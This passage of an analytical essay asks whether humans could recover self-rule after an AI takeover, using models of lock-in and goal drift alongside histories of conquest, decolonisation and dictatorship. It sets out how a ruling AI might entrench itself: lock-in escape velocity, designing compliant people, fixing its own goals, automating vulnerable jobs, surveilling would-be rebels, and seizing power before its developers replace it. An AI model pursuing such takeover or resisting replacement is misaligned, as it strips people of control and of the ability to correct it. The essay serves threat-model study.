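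Natural disasters are one possible shared cause. Ord estimated that natural events have about a 1 in 10,000 chance per century of causing an existential catastrophe for humanity. If an AI faced the same risk, it would last a million years on average. Finnveden and colleagues expect it to do better. Germs would not infect it, and large asteroids and volcanic eruptions threaten people mainly by darkening the sky and killing crops. An AI with nuclear power or several years of stored fuel could keep running until the sky cleared.

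Software is a more worrying shared cause, because identical copies have identical flaws. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Being spread around the world did not protect them. An AI could reduce this risk by updating a few machines at a time and keeping some on older versions. Finnveden and colleagues say cybersecurity is their main uncertainty about defending a dominant institution, since a single attack might do more damage in a highly centralised world.

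An intelligent opponent could deliberately look for such a flaw. Rodriguez's odds of human survival assumed that nobody was hunting the scattered groups of survivors, and the AI's odds assume that nobody is hunting its copies. A ruling AI would therefore have a strong reason to keep people away from advanced computers.

A one-in-a-million chance of a shared failure per century rules out a trillion-year reign, but the average wait would still be 100 million years. Shared failures would have to be hundreds of thousands of times more common for a breakdown to be likely within a few centuries. They might be, since nobody has ever run a system like this, but the possibility of a shared failure doesn't by itself show that one would come soon.

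### Ten years, then twenty, then forty

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), William MacAskill considers several ways in which events this century could shape the very distant future. Some would give those in power more control over what happens later, and others would leave them with fewer disruptions to deal with. He writes mainly about human rulers, but an AI could use most of the same mechanisms:

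| Mechanism | How it could prolong an AI's control |
|---|---|
| AGI-run institutions | The AIs that police and defend the world all serve the same stored goals |
| Immortality | The ruler never needs an heir |
| Design of new beings | Later generations, perhaps including humans, accept the AI's rule |
| Self-modification | The AI fixes its own preferences so that it will not reconsider them |
| Technological maturity | No important inventions remain to upset its plans |
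| Global concentration of power | No outside rival can intervene |
| A lasting advantage for defenders | Several AIs could each hold their own territory |

Of these, the design of new beings might be the most serious threat to human recovery. MacAskill suggests that people in a future dictatorship might sincerely support it because they were designed to. The dictator would then not need to watch them. An AI that controlled human reproduction and education might produce people who never wanted self-rule, so nobody would try to take back control.

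A ruler would not need all of these mechanisms from the start. MacAskill imagines a world government whose leaders can very probably hold power for 10 years. They use that time to secure another 20 years, and use those 20 to secure another 40. He calls this *lock-in escape velocity*. An AI that could barely hold on after a takeover might therefore gain lasting control.

Whether the control lasts forever depends on how quickly the risk of losing it falls. Suppose the ruler has a 10% chance of losing power in the first 10 years, 10% in the next 20, 10% in the next 40, and so on. The ruler has a 35% chance of surviving the first ten periods, a total of more than 10,000 years. But the chance of surviving every period is zero, as in the earlier model where the yearly chance of recovery falls too slowly. If the risk instead halves with each period, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, the chance of never losing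 power is about 81%. Permanent control therefore requires the ruler to become more likely to survive each successive period, even as the periods get longer.

MacAskill supports the idea by noting that popes, monarchs and dictators have often tried to entrench their beliefs by killing or expelling their opponents. This is good evidence that rulers want lasting control, but weaker evidence that they can achieve it, since many of them failed. His case that the future will differ depends on technology that does not exist yet, and he says he is not confident the relevant events will happen.

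### Would the AI still want the same things?

Error correction can preserve stored data, but it cannot prevent changes that result from a system working normally. A ruling AI would have to keep learning about the world, and its goals might not be stored separately from what it learns. Finnveden and colleagues note that human values seem to be spread across many heuristics, intuitions and habits of thought. If an AGI's values were like this, a new experience could change its goals along with its beliefs.

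Even a perfectly preserved goal may become hard to interpret. Suppose an AI has learned to maximise a company's profits. After a takeover there may be no customers, no money and no company, and two copies of the AI might disagree about what to do next.

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that immortality gives an agent stable values. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), a review of MacAskill's earlier book, he points out that firms, cities and nations can live indefinitely but often change their values. Software can also last forever in principle, he writes, yet it "consistently rots". Much of this happens because the world around a program changes. For example, an old game may not run on a new operating system. An AI that controlled every computer could prevent many such changes, but only by holding back its own technology.

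*AGI and Lock-in* suggests several ways to limit drift:

- Before an important decision, restart several copies of the original AGI, give them the facts in different orders, and compare their answers.
- Frequently reset AIs that do routine work to a state that other AIs have tested.
- Have AIs that have learned less supervise those that have learned more.
- Test AIs in simulated crises, and inspect their internal computations for signs of disloyalty.

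These precautions have gaps because testers cannot create every situation the AI might encounter. For example, an AI might behave well until somebody shows it the factors of a particular enormous number. The AI could easily check the factors, but the testers might have no practical way to find them. Inspecting the AI's computations could help, if anyone could understand them well enough.

Copies can also share a flaw in their reasoning. If one copy discovers a persuasive but mistaken argument that its goal requires something quite different, every copy that reasons the same way may find the argument convincing, so a vote among a thousand copies could be unanimous and wrong. The institution could ban its AIs from thinking about anything philosophical, an extreme option that Finnveden and colleagues mention. But new technology can raise philosophical questions, such as whether a redesigned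 AI still has the old one's goals, so a thorough ban might have to cover much of engineering too.

Finnveden and colleagues still think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal drift it wanted to, though they are less certain of this than of other parts of their case. Their confidence seems reasonable for an institution that is willing to stagnate, but harder to justify for one that keeps learning and redesigning itself.

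However, goal drift might change very little for people under the AI's rule. An AI could start out wanting to make computer chips and, ten thousand years later, want only to prove theorems, but it would need power stations for both. Since control is useful for almost any goal, the AI would usually still have a reason to keep it. Drift would help people only if the AI came to value their freedom, lost interest in ruling, or began to disagree with its own copies.

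Agents who think hard enough about ethics might tend to reach similar conclusions, whatever views they start with. Finnveden and colleagues say this isn't impossible. If those conclusions favoured human self-rule, an AI might eventually give up control voluntarily. But an AI that wanted to protect its current goals could avoid thinking about ethics.

### Quarrels among copies and rivals

Bostrom introduced the term *singleton* for a single agent that controls everything. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) contrasts a future under a singleton with one in which many AIs exist in rough balance. Palladium's *God Hates Singletons* (2023) argues that no singleton could last, because every mind and government contains competing parts. On this view, a ruling AI would need separate systems for defence, industry and intelligence gathering, and each would seek more resources. With no foreign enemy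 to unite them, they would turn on one another.

This often happens among humans, but human officials have private interests that copies of an AI might lack. Finnveden and colleagues observe that even copies of one person could come into conflict, because each would care about its own happiness. Whether an AI's copies cooperate may similarly depend on what they want. They would be rivals from the start if each wanted to be the one that keeps running, but they would have much less to fight about if they all wanted the same number of theorems proved and didn't care which copy proved them.

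Palladium also appeals to mathematics. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute spent years looking for a design for an AI whose goals would provably stay stable, and did not find one. The essay connects this failure to results such as Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which limit what a consistent formal system can prove about itself. These results are a serious obstacle to a perfect guarantee. But an AI can do without a proof that its copies will always cooperate if, in practice, the copies that cooperate outnumber those that don't.

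To prevent small disagreements from growing, Finnveden and colleagues suggest that one central group of AIs could interpret the institution's goals and all the others could defer to it. A mistake by the central group would then spread to all the others, but the institution could reduce that risk with several central groups and a fixed procedure for settling disputes between them. Finnveden and colleagues also note that China already administers close to a fifth of the world's people, so size alone should not make a world government impossible.

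Competition is harder to remove if several independent AIs share power. In *Weak point in “most important century”* (2021), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, calls lock-in one of the weakest parts of his argument about the importance of this century. He thinks technology could greatly reduce many sources of change, including death, the turnover of generations, natural disasters and governments' limited ability to monitor events. He is less sure that technology would stop societies from attacking one another.

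But Karnofsky sees several ways the fighting could end. The first society to automate scientific research might gain centuries' worth of progress over its rivals within months, and take over. The great powers might instead divide the galaxy by treaty. Or settlements in space might be much easier to defend than to attack. MacAskill also takes this last possibility seriously, although on Earth castles and trenches gave defenders only a temporary advantage.

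A reader of Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, MacAskill's summary of his essay, asks whether natural selection would return if immortal AIs with conflicting values fought one another. It might, and then no AI could count on lasting for ever. But Karnofsky thinks military competition could favour beings that are ambitious, aggressive and constantly at work. Such AIs would have little reason to devote resources to human freedom. A war between them would help people mainly if the two sides were so evenly matched that human support could decide the outcome. That would be more likely early on, while people still had something to offer.

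### Who would run the chip factories?

Soon after a takeover, an AI might depend on people to keep the electricity on and make new computers. Vermeer and Shulman both raised this problem. *AGI and Lock-in* answers it by assuming an AGI that can, by definition, do any task a human can. That is a reasonable assumption about what will eventually be possible, but an AI that knew how to run a chip factory might still lack the robots to do it.

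Suppose 10% of an AI's computers fail each year and it can't replace them. It would lose half of its computing power in less than 7 years and 90% in about 22. It could slow the decline by running its machines less or using them more efficiently, but it would need a supply of new chips within a few decades. That would mean controlling or rebuilding the long supply chains that produce them.

People would have leverage during this time. Engineers could strike or quietly damage the equipment they maintained. But the AI's dependence on workers would not guarantee that they win. Human rulers have often kept mines and factories running by paying some people and threatening others, and an AI could do the same. It would also know which jobs made it vulnerable, so it could automate those first.

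MacAskill's escape velocity applies here. The AI could rely on human labour at first, as long as it stayed in power long enough to build the robots. If that took 20 years and people had a 5% chance of overthrowing the AI each year, it would have a 36% chance of succeeding. If it took only 5 years, the chance would be 77%.

People might do this work before the takeover, because automated factories are profitable. If the AI could wait, it would then have good reason to cooperate until it no longer needed anyone. But it might have to act early if its developers were about to replace it with a newer model. It would then be much easier to defeat than an AI that took over an economy already run by machines.

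### A ruler with nobody to correct it

Competition forces governments to fix their mistakes. Japan almost entirely gave up guns during its long isolation, but began to acquire them again after American warships arrived in 1853. A ruling AI with no rivals might keep making the same mistake for thousands of years.

MacAskill treats the lack of competition as a reason for a world government to last longer, while Palladium treats it as a reason for one to fall apart. They could both be right, because a ruler without rivals can become much less competent before anybody is able to replace it. Human recovery depends on whether people become strong enough to take advantage of the decline. If the AI stagnates but still keeps people from having industry, they may gain nothing.

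Palladium also argues that every political order relies on a simplified picture of the world. Success changes the world and makes the picture outdated, so the ruler eventually has to change its values or lose control. An AI could avoid some of this by keeping the world as it was, which is why Finnveden and colleagues are so confident about millions of years of stability. But an AI that stopped developing technology might be unable to leave the Earth before the Sun makes the planet uninhabitable, in a billion years or more.

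Hanson adds that even a ruler of the whole Earth would face competition from alien civilisations in roughly a billion years. That is a fair objection to the word "forever", but humans have existed for only a few hundred thousand years, so a billion-year rule would be permanent for all practical human purposes.

### What comes after the AI

Most of these objections give reasons why a particular AI might lose power, but people wouldn't necessarily get it back. On the imaginary island, the governor's own officers might shoot him and put one of themselves in charge, but the islanders would still have a foreign governor. Similarly, a copy whose goals had drifted could replace the original AI, or a rival AI could defeat it. MacAskill thinks that an AI that disempowered or killed humanity would probably go on to build a growing civilisation of AIs, and a change of leadership in that civilisation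 might not affect people at all.

The fall of an AI could also kill the people it ruled. They might depend on it for food and electricity, and a war between AIs could destroy the supply of both. If the AI had confined everyone to a few shelters, a single failure could kill the whole population. The AI's rule would then end with no people left, and intelligent life might or might not evolve again.

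This changes an earlier result. If the yearly chance of recovery never falls, recovery is certain in the end, but only if people remain alive to recover. Suppose that an AI's rule has a 2% chance of breaking down each year. After a breakdown, there is a 60% chance that another AI takes over on the same terms, a 35% chance that everyone dies, and a 5% chance that people regain self-rule. Each new AI faces the same odds. Sooner or later people will either die out or become free, and the chance that they become free is

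5% / (5% + 35%) = 12.5%

On average, one outcome or the other would occur after only 125 years. The AIs' control would be quite short-lived, yet humans would have only a one-in-eight chance of recovery. The takeover would narrowly miss Greaves's stricter standard for an existential catastrophe but easily meet the looser one.

Humans would have better odds of recovering if the AI broke down because it could no longer make computers. No successor would be ready to take its place, and there might still be people alive who knew how to run the power stations. Such a breakdown is most likely in the first few decades, before the AI has its own factories. A collapse ten thousand years later might free people who had no idea how any of the machines worked.

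People who did regain control would also have to keep it. Karnofsky points out that a society without lock-in keeps getting new chances to fall into it, whereas a few years under a government that wants lock-in could be enough to make it last indefinitely. Survivors who rebuilt their industry would eventually be able to build another powerful AI. They and every later generation would have an excellent reason not to, but each generation would have to make that choice again.

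## What do conquest and colonial rule show about recovery?

Nobody has ever had to win back control from an AI. The closest historical case of an intelligent opponent that stayed after a catastrophe is conquest by other humans, which has happened to many peoples. Conquerors noticed revolts, adapted to them and punished their leaders. Some lost control within a few years anyway, some kept it for centuries, and some still have it.

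### How many people died in the Americas?

One of the deadliest conquests in history began when Europeans reached the Americas in 1492. No census exists from before then, so historians estimate the earlier population from tax records, army sizes, ruins and later counts. In *Earth system impacts of the European arrival and Great Dying*, Koch, Brierley and colleagues (2019) gathered 119 published regional estimates and added them up in every possible combination, without judging which were better. Their central estimate is 60.5 million people, with the middle half of their results between 44.8 and 78.2 million. Other researchers have proposed totals from about 8 million to 112 million. The lowest come from early studies that relied on colonial censuses, which were taken after many people had already died.

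By 1600 about 6 million native people remained, a fall of 54.5 million or 90%. This part of the calculation is weaker because Koch and colleagues found too few regional figures for the period after the epidemics to repeat their method, so they used the median of several published totals. Other estimates of the loss range from less than half to about 95%, partly because researchers measure it over different periods.

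Disease probably caused most of the deaths. Native Americans had no immunity to smallpox, measles or influenza, and a new disease typically killed about 30% of a population. The smallpox epidemic of 1520 killed an estimated 30–50% of the people of Mexico. These epidemics came one after another, unlike the Black Death, which was a single disease. If eight diseases each killed 30% of the people still alive, about 6% of the original population would survive.

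The conquerors made the epidemics worse by killing people in war, enslaving them and forcing them to move. Sick people had nobody to nurse them, fields went unplanted, and birth rates fell. Koch and colleagues treat epidemics as the main cause but do not calculate how many people would have died from disease alone. Some researchers have suggested that low genetic diversity made native people more vulnerable, but nobody has shown that it made the epidemics deadlier.

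Mexico's native population reached its lowest point, about 1.5 million, only around 1650. If 20 million people lived there before the conquest, a common estimate, the country's total population did not return to that level until about 1940. By then most Mexicans had both native and European ancestors. Europe's recovery from the Black Death took about half as long. Repeated epidemics explain some of the difference, but Europeans also kept their land and governments, while the survivors in Mexico had to work for their conquerors.

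### How did so few Spaniards win?

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, intending to conquer an empire of several million people. The Aztec emperor, Moctezuma, let him into the capital, Tenochtitlan, and Cortés took him hostage. The next summer the city rose against the Spaniards. Cortés lost two-thirds of his men as he fled, according to *Some Interpretive Ideas* (Fitch 2004), a teaching resource from the American Historical Association. He returned with a much larger army, and the city fell in August 1521 after a siege of about eleven weeks.

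Francisco Pizarro had 168 soldiers when he entered the Inca empire in 1532. Smallpox had already killed 30% to 50% of the people in some areas, and two brothers had just fought a civil war for the throne. Pizarro invited the winner, Atahualpa, to a meeting, then ambushed and captured him. He gave orders through Atahualpa for months before killing him, then allied with local forces to take the capital, Cuzco.

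In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) uses these conquests to argue that an AI could take over the world without overwhelming technology. The Spaniards had better weapons than their opponents, but these didn't make them invincible. Their guns were slow to reload, and they mostly fought with swords. Kokotajlo thinks they also had better strategy and diplomacy because they had done this kind of thing before. For example, Pizarro could copy Cortés, while Atahualpa had never dealt with anybody like Pizarro.

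Critics replied that disease explained much of the conquerors' success. Kokotajlo, who says he is not a historian, added a caveat that such conquests might need a time of chaos, but withdrew it after reading three long histories. His best evidence against the caveat is the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized ports around the Indian Ocean between 1506 and 1513, usually with about a thousand European soldiers and without help from a plague or civil war. But Albuquerque wanted ports rather than whole empires. The conquests of Mexico and Peru took place amid epidemics and political conflict, so they cannot show how well the Spaniards would have done without those conditions.

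The historian Matthew Restall raises a different objection in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*. He argues that native and Black allies vastly outnumbered the Spaniards. Many native people saw the war as their own civil war, with the Spaniards playing a secondary part. A review in Times Higher Education, *Heroics of social climbing cowboys* (2004), complained that Restall sometimes attacked myths that few readers still believed. But Kokotajlo's own figures support Restall on the allies. They put about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors in Cortés's 1521 attack on Tenochtitlan, so at least 98% of his army was native.

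Many of these warriors came from Tlaxcala, a state that had resisted the Aztecs for decades. According to the archaeologist David Carballo in *Native conquistadors* (2021), its leaders probably expected Spain to act like a Mesoamerican empire, which usually taxed the people it defeated and left them their own rulers and gods. Spain wanted much more direct control. The Tlaxcalans got some autonomy as a reward, but they had helped to replace a familiar empire with one they didn't understand.

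Kokotajlo and the historians disagree less than it may seem. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he calls military takeover "a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you". An AI could likewise start with few resources and gain human allies who each hoped to use it against somebody else. The historians' work suggests that these allies may misjudge what kind of ruler they are helping.

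### A slow and incomplete conquest

The fall of the two capitals did not end resistance. Fitch says the Spaniards took the rest of the sixteenth century to conquer what is now Mexico. In Guatemala, the Kaqchikel Maya fought alongside the Spaniards and then rose against them twice, the second time in 1533–35. *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography* (Dyck, 2024) reviews eight books that emphasise such resistance and the native soldiers on both sides.

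In Peru, the Spaniards installed Manco Inca as a puppet emperor, but he escaped and besieged them in Cuzco. When the siege failed, he withdrew to the mountains, where he and his sons ruled a free Inca state at Vilcabamba until 1572, forty years after Pizarro's arrival, as Covey recounts in *Inca Apocalypse*. The Incas captured horses and made Spanish prisoners produce gunpowder. Even where the Spaniards had won, they often governed through existing institutions. Mumford (2022), reviewing Covey's book, describes the conquest as a mix of violence and negotiation.

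A slow conquest gives the losing side more chances to reverse it, but in Mexico and Peru few of these chances led to lasting independence. Spain's control was weakest in the first decades and tightened as its officials learned the languages, moved people into new towns and replaced local rulers. An AI that gradually learned to govern people might also become harder to overthrow, even if it made many mistakes at first.

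### Who regained self-rule?

**The Pueblos.** Spain founded a colony among the Pueblo peoples of New Mexico in 1598. Archaeologists found that the population of one Pueblo district, Jemez, fell by 87% within a century of first contact with Europeans. In August 1680, about two dozen Pueblo communities still managed to rebel together, under a religious leader named Po'pay. Runners had carried knotted cords to each village, and people untied a knot a day to count down to the revolt. The Spaniards caught two of the runners, so the leaders attacked early. The rebels killed about 400 colonists and drove out some 2,000 more.

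The Pueblos regained self-rule before their numbers recovered, and kept it for 12 years. Their alliance broke up, and they lost self-rule again after Spanish troops returned in 1692. The Spanish put down another revolt four years later. But the Pueblos kept some of what they had won. Spain never restored the old system of forced tribute in full, and its priests became more tolerant of Pueblo religion.

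**Haiti.** In 1791, enslaved people in the French colony of Saint-Domingue rebelled. The enslaved made up about nine-tenths of a population of more than half a million. Spain, which was at war with France, armed some of the rebels. In 1802 Napoleon sent an army to regain control and restore the old order, but yellow fever killed most of his soldiers and the British navy cut off their supplies. Haiti declared independence in 1804. In 1825 France sent warships to demand compensation for the former slave owners, and Haitians were still paying off the resulting debts in 1947. The United States occupied the country from 1915 to 1934.

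The people who freed Haiti were not the Taíno, who lived on the island when Columbus arrived. The Spaniards destroyed Taíno society within a few decades. Many people in the Caribbean have Taíno ancestors, but the Taíno never regained control of the island.

In what is now Chile, a young Mapuche named Lautaro was a servant of the Spanish governor, Pedro de Valdivia. He learned how the Spaniards fought, escaped, and led an army that killed Valdivia in 1553. The Mapuche also became skilled riders. After another victory in 1598, they destroyed the Spanish towns south of the Biobío River and kept most of that land for more than 250 years. They lost it between 1861 and 1883 to the Chilean army, which had modern rifles, railways and the telegraph. A people can therefore hold out for centuries and still lose when its opponent's technology improves.

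**Decolonisation.** About 750 million people, nearly a third of humanity, lived in colonies and other dependent territories in 1945. Fewer than two million now live in territories that the United Nations lists as non-self-governing. India became independent in 1947, 190 years after the battle that gave the British East India Company control of Bengal. Seventeen African countries became independent in 1960. France left Algeria in 1962 after 132 years of rule and a war that killed hundreds of thousands of people. Portugal held Goa from 1510 until Indian troops took it in 1961.

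The table compares some of these cases. Most of the societies had no industry to recover, so the technology column gives the broader change in how people produced things.

| People | Population | Technology | Self-rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taíno | Never recovered as a separate society | Lost most of their own | Never regained |
| Pueblos | Still far below its earlier level in 1680 | Kept Spanish livestock and crops | Regained for 12 years |
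| Haitians | Grew after independence | Sugar industry collapsed | Regained in 1804, interrupted 1915–34 |
| Mapuche | Probably recovered | Gained industry as part of Chile | Kept until 1883, not regained |
| Indians under British rule | Grew despite severe famines | Some industry, with much more after independence | Regained in 1947 |
| Native nations in the United States | Probably recovered | Gained industry as part of the United States | Local matters only |

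In 2020, 9.7 million people in the United States identified as American Indian or Alaska Native, alone or in combination with another group. Koch and colleagues cite recent estimates that 2.8 to 5.7 million people lived in what are now the United States and Canada before Europeans arrived. These figures are not strictly comparable, because people's willingness to identify as native has changed, but they suggest that a population can recover in size, and have modern technology, without regaining control of its country.

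### How long do empires last?

Individual cases can mislead because people remember the most dramatic revolts. Arbesman (2011) studied 41 empires that existed between 3000 BC and AD 600 and found an average lifetime of about 220 years. *On the Life Cycle of Empires* (Ciliberti, 2025) used a larger database and found a typical lifetime of about 300 years.

Both found that the lifetimes roughly follow an exponential distribution. If T is the average lifetime, the chance that an empire lasts at least t years is

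P(lasts t years) = exp(−t/T)

This formula also describes recovery when the chance of recovering is the same every year. If empires last 220 years on average, an empire has about a 0.45% chance of ending each year, however old it is.

| Age of the empire | Share still standing, T = 220 years | Share still standing, T = 300 years |
|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 63% | 72% |
| 300 years | 26% | 37% |
| 1,000 years | 1% | 4% |

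Another study, which its researchers describe in an article on the website Resilience, found that a state's risk of ending rose over its first two centuries and then stayed high. A ruler could last for ever only if the yearly risk of losing power kept falling, and neither pattern shows this. But historians may know less about empires that fell quickly. If such empires are missing from the data, young empires were more fragile than they appear.

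The end of an empire also does not necessarily free its subjects. Spain ruled central Mexico from 1521 to 1821, but the leaders of independent Mexico were mostly of Spanish descent, and the Maya of Yucatán began a major revolt against them in 1847. The lifespans of empires therefore measure how often rulers lose power, which is an upper limit on how often conquered people regain self-rule as a result.

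### Why rulers lost control

Most colonial rulers depended on the people they ruled. Around 1900, Britain governed about 300 million Indians with roughly a thousand senior civil servants, most of them British, and a vast number of Indian clerks, police and soldiers. When sailors of the Royal Indian Navy mutinied in 1946, British officials had reason to doubt that they could rely on Indian forces much longer. In Haiti, the plantations produced nothing unless enslaved people worked. An AI would depend on people in this way only until it had robots to run its mines and factories.

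**Outside help** was often decisive. Spain armed Haitian rebels to hurt France, and China supplied guns that helped Vietnamese forces defeat the French at Dien Bien Phu in 1954. The Second World War also left Britain, France and the Netherlands with less money and fewer troops to hold their colonies. A complete AI takeover would leave no human state to provide such help, although rival AIs might arm each other's human subjects if human fighters were still useful.

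The people whom empires ruled could also learn their rulers' methods. Lautaro needed only a few years with Valdivia to learn how to beat him. Gandhi trained as a lawyer in London, and many leaders of African independence movements studied in Europe or the United States. People under an AI could learn to use some of its machines. But if its main advantage was better thinking, they might have to build another AI to match it, which a cautious ruler would forbid. They would also need advanced chips, and the factories that make those are much harder to steal or copy than horses, which could escape from Spanish camps and breed.

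Some rulers also had to answer to a public that disliked what they did. Campaigners in Britain helped end slavery in most of its colonies in the 1830s. In 1930, newspapers around the world reported that police in India had beaten unarmed protesters who did not fight back. Many French people turned against the war in Algeria after learning that their army used torture. Public disapproval worked best alongside other pressures, and it often won better treatment long before self-rule. In 1908, after an international campaign against forced labour and killings in the Congo, Belgium took the colony away from King Leopold II, but ruled it for another 52 years.

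A misaligned AI would have no voters at home to whom people could appeal. An appeal to the AI itself might still succeed if it cared slightly about people, or if it consisted of many systems that disagreed about how to treat them. Even then, the AI might respond as Belgium did, by ruling more gently without giving up control.

Revolts also succeeded because rulers knew very little about what people were planning. The Spaniards in New Mexico learned of the Pueblo plot only a day or so before it began, too late to stop it. An AI with cameras and listening devices in every village might have noticed the cords as soon as Po'pay handed them out. It could then have arrested a few people before any fighting started, so later rebels might never have learned which methods had nearly worked.

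Each of these routes would be weaker under a capable and secure AI, and several might disappear. The record of decolonisation is therefore better evidence about an AI's first years in power, when it might still have human workers, enemies and blind spots, than about later ones. *Cortés, AI Risk, and the Dynamics of Competing Conquerors* also cautions that comparisons between AIs and conquistadors depend on assumptions that may be false, for example that several AIs will compete.

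### Settlers who never left

The colonization of what became the United States, Canada and Australia is a serious objection to the claim that AI takeover would be uniquely unrecoverable. Europeans took nearly all the land and never gave it back. Aboriginal Australians have not governed their continent since the British spread across it after 1788. If human settlers can keep a people from regaining control for centuries, then lasting loss of self-rule is not new and does not require a superhuman mind.

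The objection is correct about particular peoples, and it also helps explain when conquest lasts. Britain needed Indian workers and taxpayers, but in Australia it mainly wanted land. Settlers could work most of that land without the native population, and their numbers kept growing. In 1800, newcomers and their descendants already outnumbered the roughly one million native people in the United States and Canada by between five and six to one. By the 1930s the ratio was more than 250 to one, using the low estimate of 490,000 native people that Koch and colleagues cite. A revolt that might have succeeded locally in 1800 had no chance of regaining the continent in 1930.

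Suppose the neighbouring power had sent four million farmers to the imaginary island instead of a governor and his police. If it let everybody vote after eighty years, the two million islanders would lose every referendum on independence. The settlers would have no other home to go back to, so making them leave would be far harder than wearing down a garrison.

Settlers do not always keep power. About a million people of European descent lived in Algeria in the 1950s, but they made up only about a tenth of the population, and most left in 1962. White minorities also lost power in Zimbabwe in 1980 and in South Africa in 1994. These settlers depended on African workers and never came close to outnumbering the African population.

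An AI that could copy itself would be more like the settlers of Australia than the British in India. It might want land and energy more than labour, it could multiply much faster than people, and it would have nowhere to withdraw to. Settler colonies therefore suggest that an AI could take away self-rule for good, though they also suggest that humans could do the same to other humans. The oldest of these societies are only a few centuries old, which is too short a time to show that the loss is permanent.

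But the comparison is limited, because humans still governed the native peoples who lost control of their countries. Native people could marry settlers, join the settlers' political parties and persuade the settlers' children, and some eventually gained a share in government. Māori have had their own seats in New Zealand's parliament since 1867. Bolivians elected Evo Morales, who is Aymara, as president in 2005, more than 450 years after the Spanish conquest.

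The share they gained was often insecure. In the 1950s and 1960s, the United States Congress ended its recognition of more than 100 native tribes, many of which lost land and the power to run their own affairs. Congress later restored recognition to many of them, partly because native activists could vote, sue the government and win over other citizens. People under an AI would have these options only as long as the AI allowed them.

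## Are human tyrannies less permanent than AI rule?

People can also lose self-rule to a dictator from their own country, but most dictatorships have ended, many within a generation. To compare them with AI rule, we need to know what ended these dictatorships and whether powerful AI would have prevented their fall.

### How long do dictatorships last?

A dictator can fall while his colleagues stay in power, and a new dictatorship can replace an old one. Geddes, Wright and Frantz track these events separately in *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (2014). They define a regime by the rules that determine who can become leader and who influences policy. By this definition, Iran went from one autocratic regime to another in 1979, when clerics replaced the Shah. Their dataset covers 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010, in countries with more than a million people.

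| What comes to an end | Typical time until it ends |
|---|---|
| One dictator's time in office | 7 years |
| An autocratic regime of any kind | 14 years |
| A regime led by the military or by one unconstrained person | 8 years |
| An unbroken period of autocracy | 23 or 28 years, depending on the definition of democracy |

The last row matters most for the recovery of self-rule, because people gain little from replacing one dictator with another. If the chance of democracy were the same every year, a median of 23 to 28 years would imply a yearly chance of 2.5% to 3%. That is slightly higher than the constant 2% in the earlier model, which made recovery very likely within two centuries.

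Military regimes failed at about 13% a year and monarchies at only about 2%. But even at 2% a year, a regime has a 13% chance of lasting a century and less than one chance in 500 million of lasting a thousand years. To have an even chance of lasting a thousand years, it would need a yearly risk of failure of about 0.07%.

These rates depend on what researchers count as a new regime. Djuve, Knutsen and Wig (2018), in *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution*, assembled more than 1,900 regimes, including democracies, from 1789 to 2016. They count smaller changes in the rules as new regimes, so they divide the Shahs' Iran into several, with breaks at the invasion of 1941 and the coup of 1953. Where the two datasets overlap, theirs has 925 regimes and the other has 487 autocratic regimes and democratic periods.

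They also found that regimes tend to fall in waves. In 1848, about 20% broke down after a revolution in Paris encouraged others across Europe, compared with 1% to 5% in a typical year between 1880 and the First World War. A world government would have no neighbours whose revolutions its subjects could copy.

Regimes most often end in coups, followed closely by changes that the rulers themselves direct, and least often with the natural death of a leader. According to Geddes and colleagues, dictatorships survived the fall of the dictator about half the time, and fewer than a quarter of all leadership changes brought democracy. Fewer than one in five regimes that fell to force became democracies, compared with nearly three-quarters of the rest. The most brutal regimes may be both the hardest to remove peacefully and the hardest to replace with something better, so this difference doesn't show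 that force prevents democracy.

Coups accounted for as many as half of dictators' exits in the 1960s and 1970s but less than 10% in the decade before 2012, according to SBS's *Strongmen have reason to fear the street*. Good Authority's *Autocrats now more vulnerable to being ousted by revolt*, by the same researchers, reports that the share removed by protests, strikes and riots tripled after the Cold War, from 4% to 12%. These figures stop in 2012, just after a wave of Arab uprisings, so they may exaggerate the lasting trend.

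### Berlin, Moscow and Pyongyang

Totalitarian regimes try to bring every part of people's lives under the state and its ideology. Three of the best-known had very different fates.

The Nazis ruled Germany for 12 years, until foreign armies defeated them. In July 1944 officers tried to kill Hitler with a bomb, but he survived and his police arrested thousands of people. No German movement came close to removing the regime after that.

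Communist rule in Russia lasted from 1917 to 1991, and no foreign army ended it. After Stalin died in 1953, his successors greatly reduced the killing and released many prisoners. Mikhail Gorbachev, who became leader in 1985, relaxed censorship and allowed contested elections because he hoped to strengthen the system. In August 1991 hardliners tried to reverse his reforms by force, but elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the Communist Party lost power within days.

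The Kim family has ruled North Korea since 1948, and power has passed from father to son twice. The regime survived a famine in the 1990s that killed at least several hundred thousand people. South Koreans, who speak the same language, now have more than twenty times as much income per person. But North Korea has had help from China, which sent an army to save it in 1950 and has supported its economy for decades.

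North Korea shows that a totalitarian regime can outlast its founder without reforming, but its survival doesn't show that such regimes are less likely to collapse than other autocracies. If every autocratic regime had a 5% chance of ending each year, which fits the median lifespan of 14 years, about 2% would still last 78 years by luck alone, or five or six out of 280.

### Caplan's two dangers

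In *The totalitarian threat*, Caplan (2008) considers whether the short lives of totalitarian regimes were inherent or accidental. If they were accidental, a later regime might learn how to last indefinitely. In excerpts he published on the economics website Econlib (2005), he identifies succession as the main difficulty. A regime can last only if its future leaders are as committed as its founders, and often they are not. Deng Xiaoping, for example, who came to power after Mao's death, let most Chinese people return to fairly normal lives and began to introduce markets.

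Foreign countries make succession harder. Officials who travel or read foreign newspapers may see that people elsewhere are richer and freer, and lose faith in their own system. A regime could keep its future leaders ignorant of the outside world, but then it would fall dangerously far behind its rivals. Caplan calls this the totalitarian dilemma. A world government would escape it, since it would have no rivals to keep up with and no foreign examples to hide. The two great dangers he sees are therefore movement towards world government and any technology that helps solve the problem of succession.

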